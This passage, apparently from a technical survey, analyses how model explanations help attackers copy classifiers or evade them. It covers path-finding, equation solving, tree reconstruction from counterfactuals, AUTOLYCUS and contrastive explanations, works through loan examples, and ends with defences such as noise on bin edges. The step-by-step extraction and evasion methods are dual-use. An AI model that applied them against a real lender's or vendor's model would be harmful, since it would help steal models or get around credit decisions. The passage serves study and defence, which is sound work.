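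An explanation that takes no queries to obtain therefore only has to be better than chance to save queries. Computing an explanation with 5,000 queries would waste queries here even if the explanation were perfect, because searching all twenty fields without one takes at most 100.

The effect of an error also depends on how the attacker uses the ranking. If they try the fields in ranked order, the worst ranking makes them use 100 queries, about twice the average for a blind search, but they still succeed. If they try only the top five, they fail whenever the right field ranks sixth or lower. Wrongly giving the right field a coefficient of zero is especially harmful to an attacker who limits the search this way, because they may never try that field.

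An attacker with score access can easily correct a wrong sign in the explanation, because they see the score move the wrong way and undo the change. An attacker with only hard-label access may use several queries on the same mistake. If the size of the change is limited, an unsuccessful change can also use up the allowance.

Queries do not correct an error in the explanation if the explanation also determines what the attacker tests. This is probably why the score-based image attack by Quan and colleagues stopped improving early when every probe included the SmoothGrad explanation.

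Extraction attackers have a similar problem when the explanation leads them to the wrong region. Oksuz and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may leave rare cases and some branches of a decision tree unexplored. The copy can then agree with the target on every input the attacker has queried and still be wrong elsewhere. To discover this, the attacker has to use part of the query budget on inputs the explanation did not suggest.

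## Copying a model from its exact decision rules

An exact decision rule is a condition on feature values that holds without exception, such as "refuse every applicant with a debt above 40,000". An attacker who has all of a model's rules can copy it perfectly without training anything, whereas LIME and SHAP can only suggest where a useful query might be. Several attacks aim for such a copy by using confidence scores or counterfactual explanations to locate the rules. These attacks have also served as baselines for AUTOLYCUS, the explanation-guided search of Oksuz and colleagues.

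### Following a decision tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced a path-finding attack on such trees. The attacker must be able to tell which leaf each input reached, not just its class. The researchers tested the attack on trees hosted by the company BigML, which returned a confidence value along with the class. The attacker uses the pair to identify the leaf, although in some trees many leaves share the same pair.

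The attack has five steps:

1. Query a random input and note its leaf.
2. For each numerical feature, query the lowest and highest possible values while holding the other features fixed. If the leaf changes, bisect the range to find the threshold.
3. For each categorical feature, try every category.
4. Record the values that keep the input in its leaf. Together they form the leaf's rule.
5. Add one input from each newly found leaf to a queue, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

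Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a debt above 40,000. It approves other applicants only if their accounts are more than 24 months old. The tree has three leaves: A (small debt, new account, refused with 70% confidence), B (small debt, old account, approved with 90% confidence) and C (large debt, refused with 95% confidence). Debt in thousands and account age in months are both whole numbers from 0 to 128.

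The attacker starts with a debt of 60 and an age of 10, which leads to leaf C. With the age still at 10, a debt of 0 leads to leaf A and a debt of 128 to leaf C, so a threshold lies between 0 and 128. The attacker queries debts of 64 (C), 32 (A), 48 (C), 40 (A), 44 (C), 42 (C) and 41 (C), which places the threshold between 40 and 41. Each query halves the range, so a range of 128 at a resolution of 1 takes log₂ 128 = 7 queries. At a debt of 60, ages of 0 and 128 also lead to leaf C, so the rule for leaf C does not involve age.

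| Leaf | Starting input (debt, age) | Rule | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60, 10 | Debt above 40 | 12 |
| A | 40, 10 | Debt up to 40, age up to 24 | 9 |
| B | 40, 128 | Debt up to 40, age above 24 | 8 |

If the attacker reuses earlier answers, copying the whole tree takes 29 queries, out of 16,641 possible inputs. Eight of those queries are spent on leaf B, mostly to find the debt threshold a second time, because the attack searches every feature again at each leaf.

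Leaf identifiers make this search reliable. When the other features stay fixed, each leaf covers a single interval of any one feature, so if both ends of a range lead to the same leaf, every value between them does too. The same is not true of class labels, because a range with refusals at both ends can contain approvals. If two leaves share an identifier, the attacker may likewise see the same identifier at both ends of a range and miss a threshold between them.

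### Leaving fields blank

Some services accept inputs with missing values. If an input lacks the feature tested at a node of a BigML decision tree, it stops there, and the service returns the prediction and confidence stored at that node. Tramèr and colleagues use these responses to recover the tree from the top down.

In the loan example, the attacker first submits an empty application, which stops at the top of the tree. Filling in only the age changes nothing, but filling in only the debt leads to a different node, so the first test must be on debt. The attacker finds the debt threshold by bisection with the age still blank, then repeats the process on each side of that threshold. This takes 21 queries instead of 29 because the attacker searches for each threshold only once.

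The saving is much larger for most real trees. These are some of the results for public BigML trees, with agreement measured on test data:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, full inputs | Agreement | Queries, blanks allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak preferences | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
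| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| Tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

On the steak survey, the search with full inputs used slightly fewer queries only because it missed most of the leaves. The tree has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. Path-finding is therefore exact only if the identifiers are distinct enough and no two thresholds are closer together than the chosen resolution.

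Copying a model from its exact decision rules also takes many queries for the information it recovers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports 66 to 317 queries per parameter with full inputs and 44 to 91 with incomplete ones.

### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

A logistic regression needs only about one query per parameter if the service returns exact probabilities. The attacker can reverse the model's last step, which turns the weighted sum of the features into a probability p:

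ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries determine them all.

Suppose the lender uses a logistic regression on debt in thousands and account age in months. An application with zero for both has a refusal probability of 0.269, which makes the left side of the equation −1, so the constant is −1. A debt of 20 with an age of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a left side of 0. The left side has risen by 1, so the weight for debt is 1/20 = 0.05. A debt of 0 with an age of 50 gives a probability of 0.119 and a left side of −2. This is 1 below the constant, so the weight for age is −1/50 = −0.02. After these three queries, the attacker can calculate the lender's decision for any application.

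Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regressions on six datasets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. With c classes, the number rises to c × (d + 1). Neural networks also give equations, but the attacker can solve them only approximately. Copying a network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data.

The attacks on Amazon's service needed more queries because Amazon, by default, sorted the values of each numerical feature into bins before applying the regression. Unlike LIME's bins, these were part of the target model, so its score could jump at a bin edge, and the attacker first had to find the edges by bisection. The attacks took 644 queries in total for Iris and 1,485 for Adult Income.

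### Copying from labels alone

Equation solving fails if the service returns only the class. An older method by Lowd and Meek works on two-class linear models. It bisects between inputs of different classes to find points on the boundary, then calculates the weights from those points. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this method, roughly 50 times as many as when the service returned scores. They also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy, queries inputs near the copy's boundary and trains it again. After 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs.

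*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018) tested the extraction of decision trees from labels alone. It used importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), a method for choosing which inputs from a pool to label. For each input, the attacker compares the current tree with an alternative that gives this input a different class, for example by relabelling one leaf. If the alternative would make only slightly more errors on the answers collected so far, those answers do not settle the input's class, and the attacker queries it. Otherwise, the attacker queries it only with some probability p, and gives the answer a weight of 1/p to make up for similar inputs that were skipped.

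Even after going through 8,600 inputs, an attacker using this method with the constants from an earlier experiment on trees would still query every input for which the two error rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. This may help explain why complicated trees take so many queries. Oksuz and colleagues cite figures of 361 queries for IWAL on Iris and 244,188 on Adult Income.

### Training a copy on counterfactuals

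A counterfactual explanation gives the attacker a second labelled input for each query, because the counterfactual is guaranteed to belong to another class. An attack by Aïvodji and colleagues trains the copy on both inputs. DualCF, by Wang and colleagues, also queries the service with the counterfactual to get a counterfactual for it.

The loan tree shows why the extra step helps. An applicant with an old account and a debt of 60 is refused, and the nearest counterfactual is a debt of 40. A decision tree trained on these two points would typically put its threshold halfway between them, at 50. The counterfactual of 40 is 41, the nearest debt that leads to refusal. Adding 41 to the training data moves the threshold to 40.5.

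Neither attack can prove that the copy is complete, because no query shows that the attacker has found every boundary. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, tested both attacks on trees and forests, using either the exact nearest counterfactuals or ones found heuristically by a program called DiCE. The heuristic ones usually produced better copies. Khouna and colleagues suggest that they are more varied, since they do not all lie right beside a boundary. Copies were also better when the attacker knew whether the target was a tree or a forest and trained the same type of model, but knowing the target's settings, such as its maximum depth, did not help.

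### Rebuilding a tree from nearest counterfactuals

Their own method, the Tree Reconstruction Attack, makes use of the fact that a counterfactual is the nearest one. It works on boxes, which are ranges of values for all the features:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible input.
2. Query the centre of the box for its class and for the nearest input inside the box with a different class.
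3. If there is such an input, cut the box in two at the feature value where it differs from the centre, and add both parts to the queue. If it differs in several features, make a cut for each.
4. If there is none, the whole box has the same class and needs no further queries.

For the loan tree, the first centre has a debt of 64 and an age of 64, which the lender refuses. The nearest approved input has a debt of 40 and the same age, so the attacker cuts the box at a debt of 40. The part with larger debts contains no approvals and needs no further search. The centre of the other part has a debt of 20 and an age of 64, which the lender approves. The nearest refusal has an age of 24, so the attacker makes the second cut there. With two more queries, the attacker confirms that each remaining part contains only one class.

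The attack has taken five queries, compared with 29 for path-finding. Each counterfactual replaces a whole bisection. Counterfactuals also make leaf identifiers unnecessary, because the attacker learns directly whether a box contains more than one class. The copy gives the same answer as the target on every input, although its tests may come in a different order.

The same approach works on random forests, which path-finding cannot copy. A forest combines the votes of many trees, but each tree splits the input space at fixed feature values, so a single tree, possibly a very large one, can represent the whole forest.

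#### How many queries it takes

If feature i has sᵢ different thresholds anywhere in the model, they divide the input space into at most ∏(sᵢ + 1) cells. The worst-case number of queries proved by Khouna and colleagues simplifies to

2 · ∏ (sᵢ + 1) − 1

With one threshold on each of two features, this gives 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7. The loan tree took only five because its first cut separated out a region that needed no further work. In the worst case, both parts still contain the other threshold after the first cut.

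Khouna and colleagues compare this with an attacker who already knows the model and only has to prove that it is correct. That attacker needs at least 2n + 1 queries for n thresholds, which is five here, so the ratio of the two query counts is 7/5. They prove that no attack that cuts boxes in this way can guarantee a better ratio. But the ratio grows very quickly with the number of features. For twenty features with one threshold each, the worst case is 2,097,151 queries, compared with 41 for the attacker who knows the model. The paper also gives a shorter bound, O(∏ sᵢ), which hides this growth because the product is 1 when each feature has one threshold.

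In the experiments on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, the attack needed far fewer queries than the worst case. It copied the forests exactly with an average of 74 to 148 queries, even though some forests had more than 9,000 nodes. The two attacks that train on counterfactuals reached 98% to 100% agreement on test data. Each was given a fixed 3,000 queries, so the results don't show how many it needed.

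However, COMPAS is an easy case because it has only five features, three of which are yes-or-no. A large forest therefore has few distinct thresholds to use and must repeat many of them. On single trees, the attack usually needed far fewer queries than path-finding, often orders of magnitude fewer. The gap was smaller for large trees on Adult Income and on a student-records dataset, which had the most features.

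#### What the service must supply

The attack needs an unusually powerful explanation service, one that can find the exact nearest counterfactual inside a box the attacker chooses and report with certainty when the box contains none. In the experiments, a program called OCEAN did this by solving an optimisation problem built from the target's own trees. An outsider doesn't have those trees, so the service would have to run OCEAN itself.

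If the counterfactual is not the nearest, it may lie beyond the threshold, and the attacker will cut the box in the wrong place. If the service also searches outside the box, the nearest counterfactual may lie there. The attacker then knows only that the class does not change within that distance of the centre, which may leave the corners of the box unchecked. If the service misses an existing counterfactual, the attacker may stop searching a box too early. Magara and colleagues point out that deployed explanation services rarely offer a search confined to a box.

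### AUTOLYCUS against the exact attacks

Oksuz and colleagues compare AUTOLYCUS with path-finding, equation solving and IWAL. All the rival attacks have a reported agreement of 100%.

| Dataset and target model | Rival attack | Rival's queries | AUTOLYCUS queries | AUTOLYCUS agreement | Explanation | Seeds per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | Path-finding | 246 | 10 | 100% | LIME | 1 |
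| Iris, decision tree | IWAL | 361 | 10 | 100% | LIME | 1 |
| Iris, logistic regression | Equation solving | 644 | 100 | 100% | LIME | 1 |
| Breast Cancer, logistic regression | Equation solving | 644 to 1,485 (estimate) | 100 | 99.2% | SHAP | 5 |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | Equation solving | 1,485 | 1,000 | 99.8% | SHAP | 5 |
| Adult Income, decision tree | Path-finding | 18,323 | 1,000 | 93.7% | SHAP | 5 |
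| Adult Income, decision tree | IWAL | 244,188 | 1,000 | 93.7% | SHAP | 5 |

AUTOLYCUS uses the fewest queries in every row, but the query counts are not directly comparable because the attacks use different outputs from the model. Path-finding and equation solving need confidence values, AUTOLYCUS needs a label and an explanation, and IWAL gets only labels. The attacks therefore suit different services, and an attacker may not be able to choose between them.

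Oksuz and colleagues took the results for rival attacks from earlier papers instead of running those attacks on their own target models. For path-finding, they used a rerun by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The rival attacks may therefore have been tested on trees of a different size, and tree size strongly affects the number of queries.

The figures for equation solving are especially misleading. The 644 and 1,485 queries come from the attacks on Amazon and include the search for its bin edges. Oksuz and colleagues guessed the range for Breast Cancer from those two numbers. Without Amazon's bins, the formula gives 15 queries for Iris, which has four features and three classes, and 31 for their Breast Cancer data, which have 30 features. Adult Income would take 15 queries with its original 14 features, or 109 with the 108 features Tramèr and colleagues made by splitting up its categories.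 AUTOLYCUS used 100 queries each for Iris and Breast Cancer, and 1,000 for Adult Income. If the service returns exact probabilities, equation solving needs fewer queries and copies the model exactly.

The label-only attacks would have been a closer comparison for logistic regression. Oksuz and colleagues leave out adaptive retraining and the Lowd–Meek attack, saying that they concern other types of model, but Tramèr and colleagues ran both on logistic regressions. Adaptive retraining passed 99% agreement after an average of 827 queries, without using explanations. That average comes from different datasets, so it does not show which attack is better, but it makes a large advantage from SHAP unlikely.

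The query counts also leave out the thousands of model evaluations behind each LIME explanation. The attacker doesn't pay for these if the service provides the explanations, but charging for each evaluation would reverse the order of the first row. The AUTOLYCUS attacker also starts with real records, while path-finding starts with a random input. On Iris, with SHAP and five seeds per class, copies made with 10 queries were about as close to the target as copies trained on the seeds alone.

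Finally, 100% means different things in different columns. The Iris test set contains about 22 flowers, and a copy can match the target on all of them with slightly different thresholds, whereas path-finding recovers the thresholds themselves. The AUTOLYCUS figures may also come from the best of many copies. The comparison with path-finding on Adult Income is the most informative, because the difference in queries is large and the copy is clearly incomplete. At 93.7% agreement, it would disagree with the target on about 460 of the roughly 7,300 test records.

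### A partial copy or a complete one

With a budget of 1,000 queries, an attacker would get a usable copy of the Adult Income tree from AUTOLYCUS. Path-finding would still be searching, and it isn't designed to produce a copy before it finishes. With a larger budget, the extra queries may be worth it. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, path-finding's 18,323 queries would cost $1.83, compared with $0.10 for 1,000. Time could matter more, because at the half second per query that Tramèr and colleagues measured on BigML, path-finding would take about two and a half hours and AUTOLYCUS about eight minutes.

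Exact attacks can produce a first copy quickly. The Tree Reconstruction Attack gives each new box a provisional class, so the attacker can stop at any time and still have a working tree. At every query budget tested, these unfinished trees agreed with the target more often than the copies trained on counterfactuals. Stronger access makes this possible, since each reply reveals an exact threshold or rules out a whole box.

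The attacker also knows which parts of an unfinished reconstruction to trust, because the completed boxes are certain to be correct and the boxes still in the queue are unexplored. With an AUTOLYCUS copy, the attacker can estimate how often it is wrong by testing it on labelled inputs held back for that purpose, but cannot tell which regions contain the errors or prove that none remain.

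## Finding the features to change from exact explanations

An attacker who wants just one loan approved only needs to know which fields to change together, not all of the lender's rules. LIME and SHAP can suggest candidates, but an exact explanation shows whether changing a given group of fields can alter the decision at all.

### Two kinds of exact explanation

An abductive explanation is a minimal set A of features whose current values guarantee the answer. For an input x and a target model f, this means:

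for every input x′, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in A, then f(x′) = f(x)

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of features whose change can alter the answer:

for some input x′, x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A set is minimal if it stops working when it loses any of its features. A different set may still have fewer features.

An evasion attacker wants a contrastive explanation, and can derive all of them from a complete list of the abductive ones. Every contrastive set shares a feature with every abductive set. If it missed one, changing the contrastive set would leave that abductive set untouched, and the untouched set would guarantee the old answer. Conversely, if a group of features includes at least one from every abductive set, the features outside the group contain no complete abductive set. They therefore do not guarantee the answer, and some change within the group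 alters it. The contrastive explanations are thus the minimal sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation, and the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive one.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves this by adapting a result from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. An earlier version of the result, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), does not depend on a particular input. It shows that every combination of feature values that guarantees a class conflicts with every combination that rules it out, because the two require different values for at least one feature.

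### A rule with three conditions

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant if her account is new (x₁) and receives no salary (x₂), or if her debt is above 40,000 (x₃). The rule for refusal is "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". An applicant who meets all three conditions has the input (1,1,1).

Her abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, since her values for either set are enough for a refusal. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with both, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. To get approval, she has to state a lower debt and either use an older account or show a salary.

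A linear model fitted to all eight possible inputs with equal weights gives these scores:

| Condition | Average refusal if true | Average refusal if false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account (x₁) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| No salary (x₂) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Large debt (x₃) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

An attacker who follows this ranking changes the debt first and queries (1,1,0), which the lender refuses. The attacker then changes the account as well and queries (0,1,0), which the lender approves. The exact explanation shows in advance that no single change will work and that two are enough, but it saves only one query here because the ranking starts with the right feature.

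A ranking can also start with a change that the attacker does not need. Suppose a loan application has room for three earlier loans, and the lender refuses anyone who declares a loan and either has no guarantor or made late payments on that loan. An applicant has no guarantor and declares three loans, all with late payments. The same kind of linear fit gives "no guarantor" the highest score, 0.30, followed by 0.27 for each declared loan and 0.14 for each record of late payments. An attacker who follows this ranking adds a guarantor and then leaves out the three loans, making four changes. The smallest contrastive explanation contains only the three loans. If the attacker can make at most three changes, following the ranking fails.

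An exact explanation can also show that an attack cannot succeed, however many queries the attacker makes. In the first example, {x₃} is an abductive explanation, so if the lender checks the debt against a credit register, it will refuse the applicant whatever she enters in the other two fields.

However, a single abductive explanation can mislead the attacker. If the service returns {x₁, x₂}, the attacker may enter an older account and a salary, and the lender will still refuse because of the debt. One contrastive explanation is enough for an attack, but to be sure of deriving one from abductive explanations, the attacker needs all of them.

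### From features to values

For a feature with many possible values, such as debt, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some other value will change the class, perhaps together with changes to other features. The combinations in the 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues specify the values. Of the combinations that rule out the current class, the attacker chooses the one nearest to the input, copies its values, and leaves the other features unchanged. The result is the nearest input with a different class.

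They tested this on neural networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6. To keep the problem small, they made every pixel black or white and allowed changes only within a small patch. For one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and any single black pixel in it guaranteed the answer "5". This gave 20 one-pixel explanations, and the only way to rule out "5" was to make all 20 pixels white. The network classified that image as a 6.

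LIME would probably not identify any of the pixels in such a case. If it set each of the 20 pixels to black or white at random, only one copy in 1,048,576 would have all 20 white. With 1,000 copies, the attacker would almost certainly see "5" every time, so all the coefficients would be zero.

The local version can also supply new values for the features, because the program proves that a set is contrastive by finding an altered input with a different answer. But the smallest set of features does not always allow the smallest change in values, so an attacker who wants to stay close to the original input may do better to change three features slightly than one by a lot.

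### Anchors: rules tested on samples

Anchors produces rules without access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always leads to the same answer. Its precision is the share of altered inputs meeting the conditions that receive the original answer:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets A)

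Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one with the highest estimated precision. It samples more altered inputs for the leading candidates until the estimates are reliable enough to choose between them. Among rules that are precise enough, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer those with high coverage, which apply to a large share of the sampled inputs. The default software looks for the shortest rule instead, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), because short rules tend to have higher coverage.

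In the three-condition example, with all eight inputs equally likely, the rule "debt above 40,000" has a precision of 1, while a rule with only x₁ or only x₂ has a precision of 0.75. Anchors would return the debt rule and stop. The rule is correct, but an attacker who takes it as the only reason for the refusal will lower the debt and still be refused. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that an anchor provides too little information to predict the answer for an input that does not meet all its conditions.

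The anchor for an approved applicant is more useful to an attacker, because it describes values that usually lead to approval. In one example, a model of Lending Club loans predicts a good loan if the credit score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000. An attacker whose score is already in that range could enter a loan amount within the other.

This can still fail, because the precision is an average over sampled inputs. For tabular data, the sampler keeps the rule's conditions and takes the other values from a real record. A risky applicant may be among the exceptions because of their other fields, and exceptions can make up as much as 5% of the samples. Estimating the precision also requires queries if the attacker does it. Even if every answer agrees, it takes 59 samples to be 95% confident that one rule has a precision of at least 0.95, and the search has to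 compare several rules.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends the duality to guarantees that hold only with a given probability. The counterpart is a set of features whose change alters the class with more than a given probability. That probability would be a lower bound on the chance of success for an attacker who changes those features at random. An anchor's precision gives no such bound, because it describes what happens when the listed features stay the same.

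### LORE: counterfactual rules from a local tree

LORE answers the attacker's question more directly. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed it for tables with two possible answers. It works in four steps:

1. Use a genetic algorithm to create inputs close to the original, half of them by searching for the same answer and half for the other answer.
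2. Train a small decision tree on these inputs and the target model's answers.
3. Follow the original input through the tree to get a rule for the current answer.
4. Find the paths to the other answer that require the fewest conditions to change, and return them as counterfactual rules.

In a loan example, the applicant is 22 years old, has no job or car, and wants to borrow 10,000. The loan is refused under a rule that covers applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. Two counterfactual rules lead to approval. The first requires an age above 25 and an amount of at most 5,000, and the second requires a job as a clerk and a car. From either one, the attacker learns which fields to change and what values to enter. If the lender checks ages but not jobs or cars, the attacker would do better to try the second counterfactual rule.

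On the three-condition example, LORE could recover both contrastive explanations. A tree trained on all eight inputs tests the debt first. If the debt is small, it then tests the account and the salary. Two paths in the tree lead to approval, and each requires the applicant to change two conditions.

These rules are exact for the local tree but not for the target model. Guidotti and colleagues built an altered input from each counterfactual rule and checked whether the target model gave the same answer as the tree. Average agreement across all their datasets and models was only 58.8%. Because there are only two possible answers and the tree predicts that each altered input will switch the answer, this is roughly the success rate of an attacker who tries each rule once. When they instead trained the tree on existing records and randomly generated inputs, agreement was 49.4%.

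One likely reason for the failures is that LORE places the altered input just past the tree's threshold. If the tree puts the debt limit at 14,000 and the lender's real limit is 12,000, the lender will still reject an applicant with a debt of 13,999. The attacker can correct this by moving the input further in the same direction, but that will not help if the tree omits a necessary feature.

Random variation affects both LORE and Anchors. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same inputs and measured the overlap between the sets of features in the rules, where 1 means the sets are identical. For a support vector machine trained on German credit data, the average overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. An attacker who ran Anchors twice could therefore get two quite different rules for the same credit refusal.

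An attacker also needs many queries to compute LORE. With the default settings, LORE evaluates 1,000 inputs in each of ten generations, which takes about 10,000 queries if the attacker does not reuse answers. That is twice LIME's default for tabular data.

### What a guarantee costs in queries

An ordinary query reveals the answer for one input, whereas an abductive explanation gives the answer for every input that shares certain values. To prove that the values of five fields guarantee a refusal from a model with 20 yes-or-no fields, an attacker who knows nothing about how the model works has to try every combination of the other 15, which takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 queries. Trying every combination is feasible for very small problems. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points out that both kinds of explanation can be computed efficiently from a complete table of inputs and answers, but the table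 for 20 fields has 1,048,576 rows.

Small contrastive explanations take far fewer queries to find. The attacker can test all 20 single changes and all 190 pairs with 210 queries. This finds every contrastive explanation with one or two fields. If the model's answer never changes, this proves that the attacker must change at least three fields. Fields with many possible values need more queries, and a proof would have to cover every value.

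The formal methods avoid this enumeration by reasoning about a complete description of the model. In the 2019 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues describe their setting as close to black-box, but they assume an oracle that can decide whether a condition guarantees an answer for all inputs. An ordinary prediction service does not offer such an oracle, so the attacker needs either the model itself or an owner who runs the oracle and returns the explanations. The counterfactual oracle for copying trees also requires the owner's cooperation.

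An attacker could also compute exact explanations on a copy of the target, but the guarantee then covers only the copy, unless the copy is complete, as it is after a successful path-finding attack on a decision tree. A copy trained to imitate the target might agree with it on 95% of inputs, and the altered input may be among the other 5%.

### Exact evasion of tree ensembles

For a single decision tree with yes-or-no features, the time to compute all contrastive explanations grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of features, according to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). Ensembles are harder because a solver has to consider how the outputs of many trees combine.

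In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found every explanation of both kinds for boosted-tree models built with XGBoost. The models had 50 trees per class, each with a depth of 3. The table gives averages per input:

| Dataset | Solver calls | Seconds | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 88 | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| Lending | 16 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 157 | 1.0 | 21.1 |
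| COMPAS | 27 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| German credit | 748 | 16.9 | 66.8 |
| Spambase | 75 | 2.9 | 10.6 |

An attacker who has the trees could therefore compute an exact evasion in seconds for most inputs, without querying the target model. Finding one contrastive explanation takes less work than finding them all. The average contrastive explanation contained between 1.4 and 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and many contained only one. When changing one feature is enough, an attacker without the trees may find it by changing one field at a time, so the formal method helps mainly on inputs that require several changes together.

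In another experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking with exact explanations of an XGBoost model that distinguished real handwritten digits from generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average, and compared them with the same number of top-ranked SHAP pixels. The overlap was 40%. A random choice of 60 of the 784 pixels would overlap by about 8%, so SHAP's ranking was far better than chance but missed most of the pixels in the smallest contrastive explanations.

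For tree ensembles, *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares Anchors with PyXAI, a tool that derives its explanations from the trees themselves. Every anchor had a precision above the 0.95 threshold, while PyXAI's explanations almost always had a precision of 1. This difference matters little to an attacker who can test the result with one query, but more to one who wants to permanently rule out a group of features.

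### Scaling to neural networks

Exact explanations remain hard to compute for all but small neural networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that the strictest kind is hard to compute beyond networks with tens of non-linear activations, the units that make a network more than a linear formula. Each explanation requires many calls to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer. In the worst case, the time for each call grows exponentially.

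FaVeX can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of activations because it allows some verifier calls to time out. It divides the features into those the verifier proved irrelevant as a group, those for which it found a change in the classifier's answer, and those it could not decide. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 activations, the older kind of explanation covered much of the image because it included every undecided pixel, while the pixels with a proven change of answer covered only a small part.

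Changing only one of these pixels may not be enough to change the model's answer. In a nine-feature example, the verifier finds that the answer can change when it varies the sixth feature, but it can also vary the first five at the same time. Those five are irrelevant as a group only as long as the sixth stays fixed.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which two features are each irrelevant alone but change the answer together, as the new account and the large debt do in the three-condition example. To avoid this problem, FAME calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of features. Because the limit may be too high, FAME can keep features that do not matter, but the features it discards cannot change the answer within the permitted range. It produced the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet image classifier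 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods are intractable.

Both methods normally limit how much each pixel may change. An attacker who keeps to the same limit can safely ignore the discarded pixels, but this guarantee no longer applies if the attacker makes larger changes.

Finding an evasion is usually easier than proving an explanation, so the formal methods use adversarial attacks to speed up their search. FaVeX runs an attack on a restricted set of features, and *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses batches of attacks that change few features of a text classifier's input. An attacker with full access to a neural network could run such attacks directly. The formal explanation would add a proof that certain changes cannot work.

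### LIME and rules under the same query budget

None of these papers compares LIME-guided evasion with rule-guided evasion under equal query budgets. Guidotti and colleagues compare LORE with LIME and Anchors, but they measure how well each explanation imitates the target model and, for LORE and Anchors, how stable the rules are. The 58.8% agreement they report on counterfactual inputs can't be compared with a figure for LIME, because LIME does not return a complete altered input.

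A fair comparison would give both attackers the same starting inputs, fields to change and limit on changes, and would count the samples used to compute the explanations. If the service provided the explanations, LORE would have the advantage of listing several changes to make together, while an attacker using LIME's ranking would still have to find out how many changes are necessary. If the attackers had to compute their own explanations, neither method would help much on a model with twenty yes-or-no fields, since an attacker can already find every successful change of one or two fields with 210 ordinary queries.

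## What a service can withhold, blur or monitor

A service can return less of the explanation, make its replies less precise, limit or monitor queries, or train the model to resist altered inputs. Each measure blocks one step of an attack, but the attacker can often take that step another way. A lender cannot stop explaining its decisions altogether, because refused applicants in the EU and the US have a legal right to reasons.

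### Fewer features and no thresholds

A shorter list of features gives the attacker less of the ranking, but it can still shorten the search considerably. In the earlier example, the attacker had to change three of a loan application's twenty fields together and try five new values for each, so a blind search took up to 142,500 inputs. If the lender names two of the three fields, the attacker only has to find the third among the other 18, which takes up to 18 × 125 = 2,250 inputs, about 63 times fewer. If the lender names only one, the other two could be any of 171 pairs, and the search takes up to 21,375 inputs.

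A shorter list of features should matter less for extraction, where random features worked about as well as ranked ones on average. Magara and colleagues found that removing LIME's intervals does not stop an adaptive attacker, who can estimate the bin edges from their own data.

Withholding outputs works better against attacks that need exact information. The Tree Reconstruction Attack cannot run without counterfactuals, and the path-finding attack cannot tell leaves apart if the service returns only the class.

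### Noise on the bin edges

In the AUTOLYCUS paper, Oksuz and colleagues discuss five countermeasures. They tested three and only argued about the other two:

| Countermeasure | Evidence | Result or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the target model's training data | Tested | No significant effect on the model's boundaries, and the attack still worked |
| Noise on LIME's bin edges, drawn once | Tested on the crop data | Slightly better copies |
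| Noise on LIME's bin edges, redrawn at each query | Tested on the crop data | Better copies, with a larger gain than from fixed noise |
| Noise on SHAP scores | Argued | Errors in the ranking even out over many queries |
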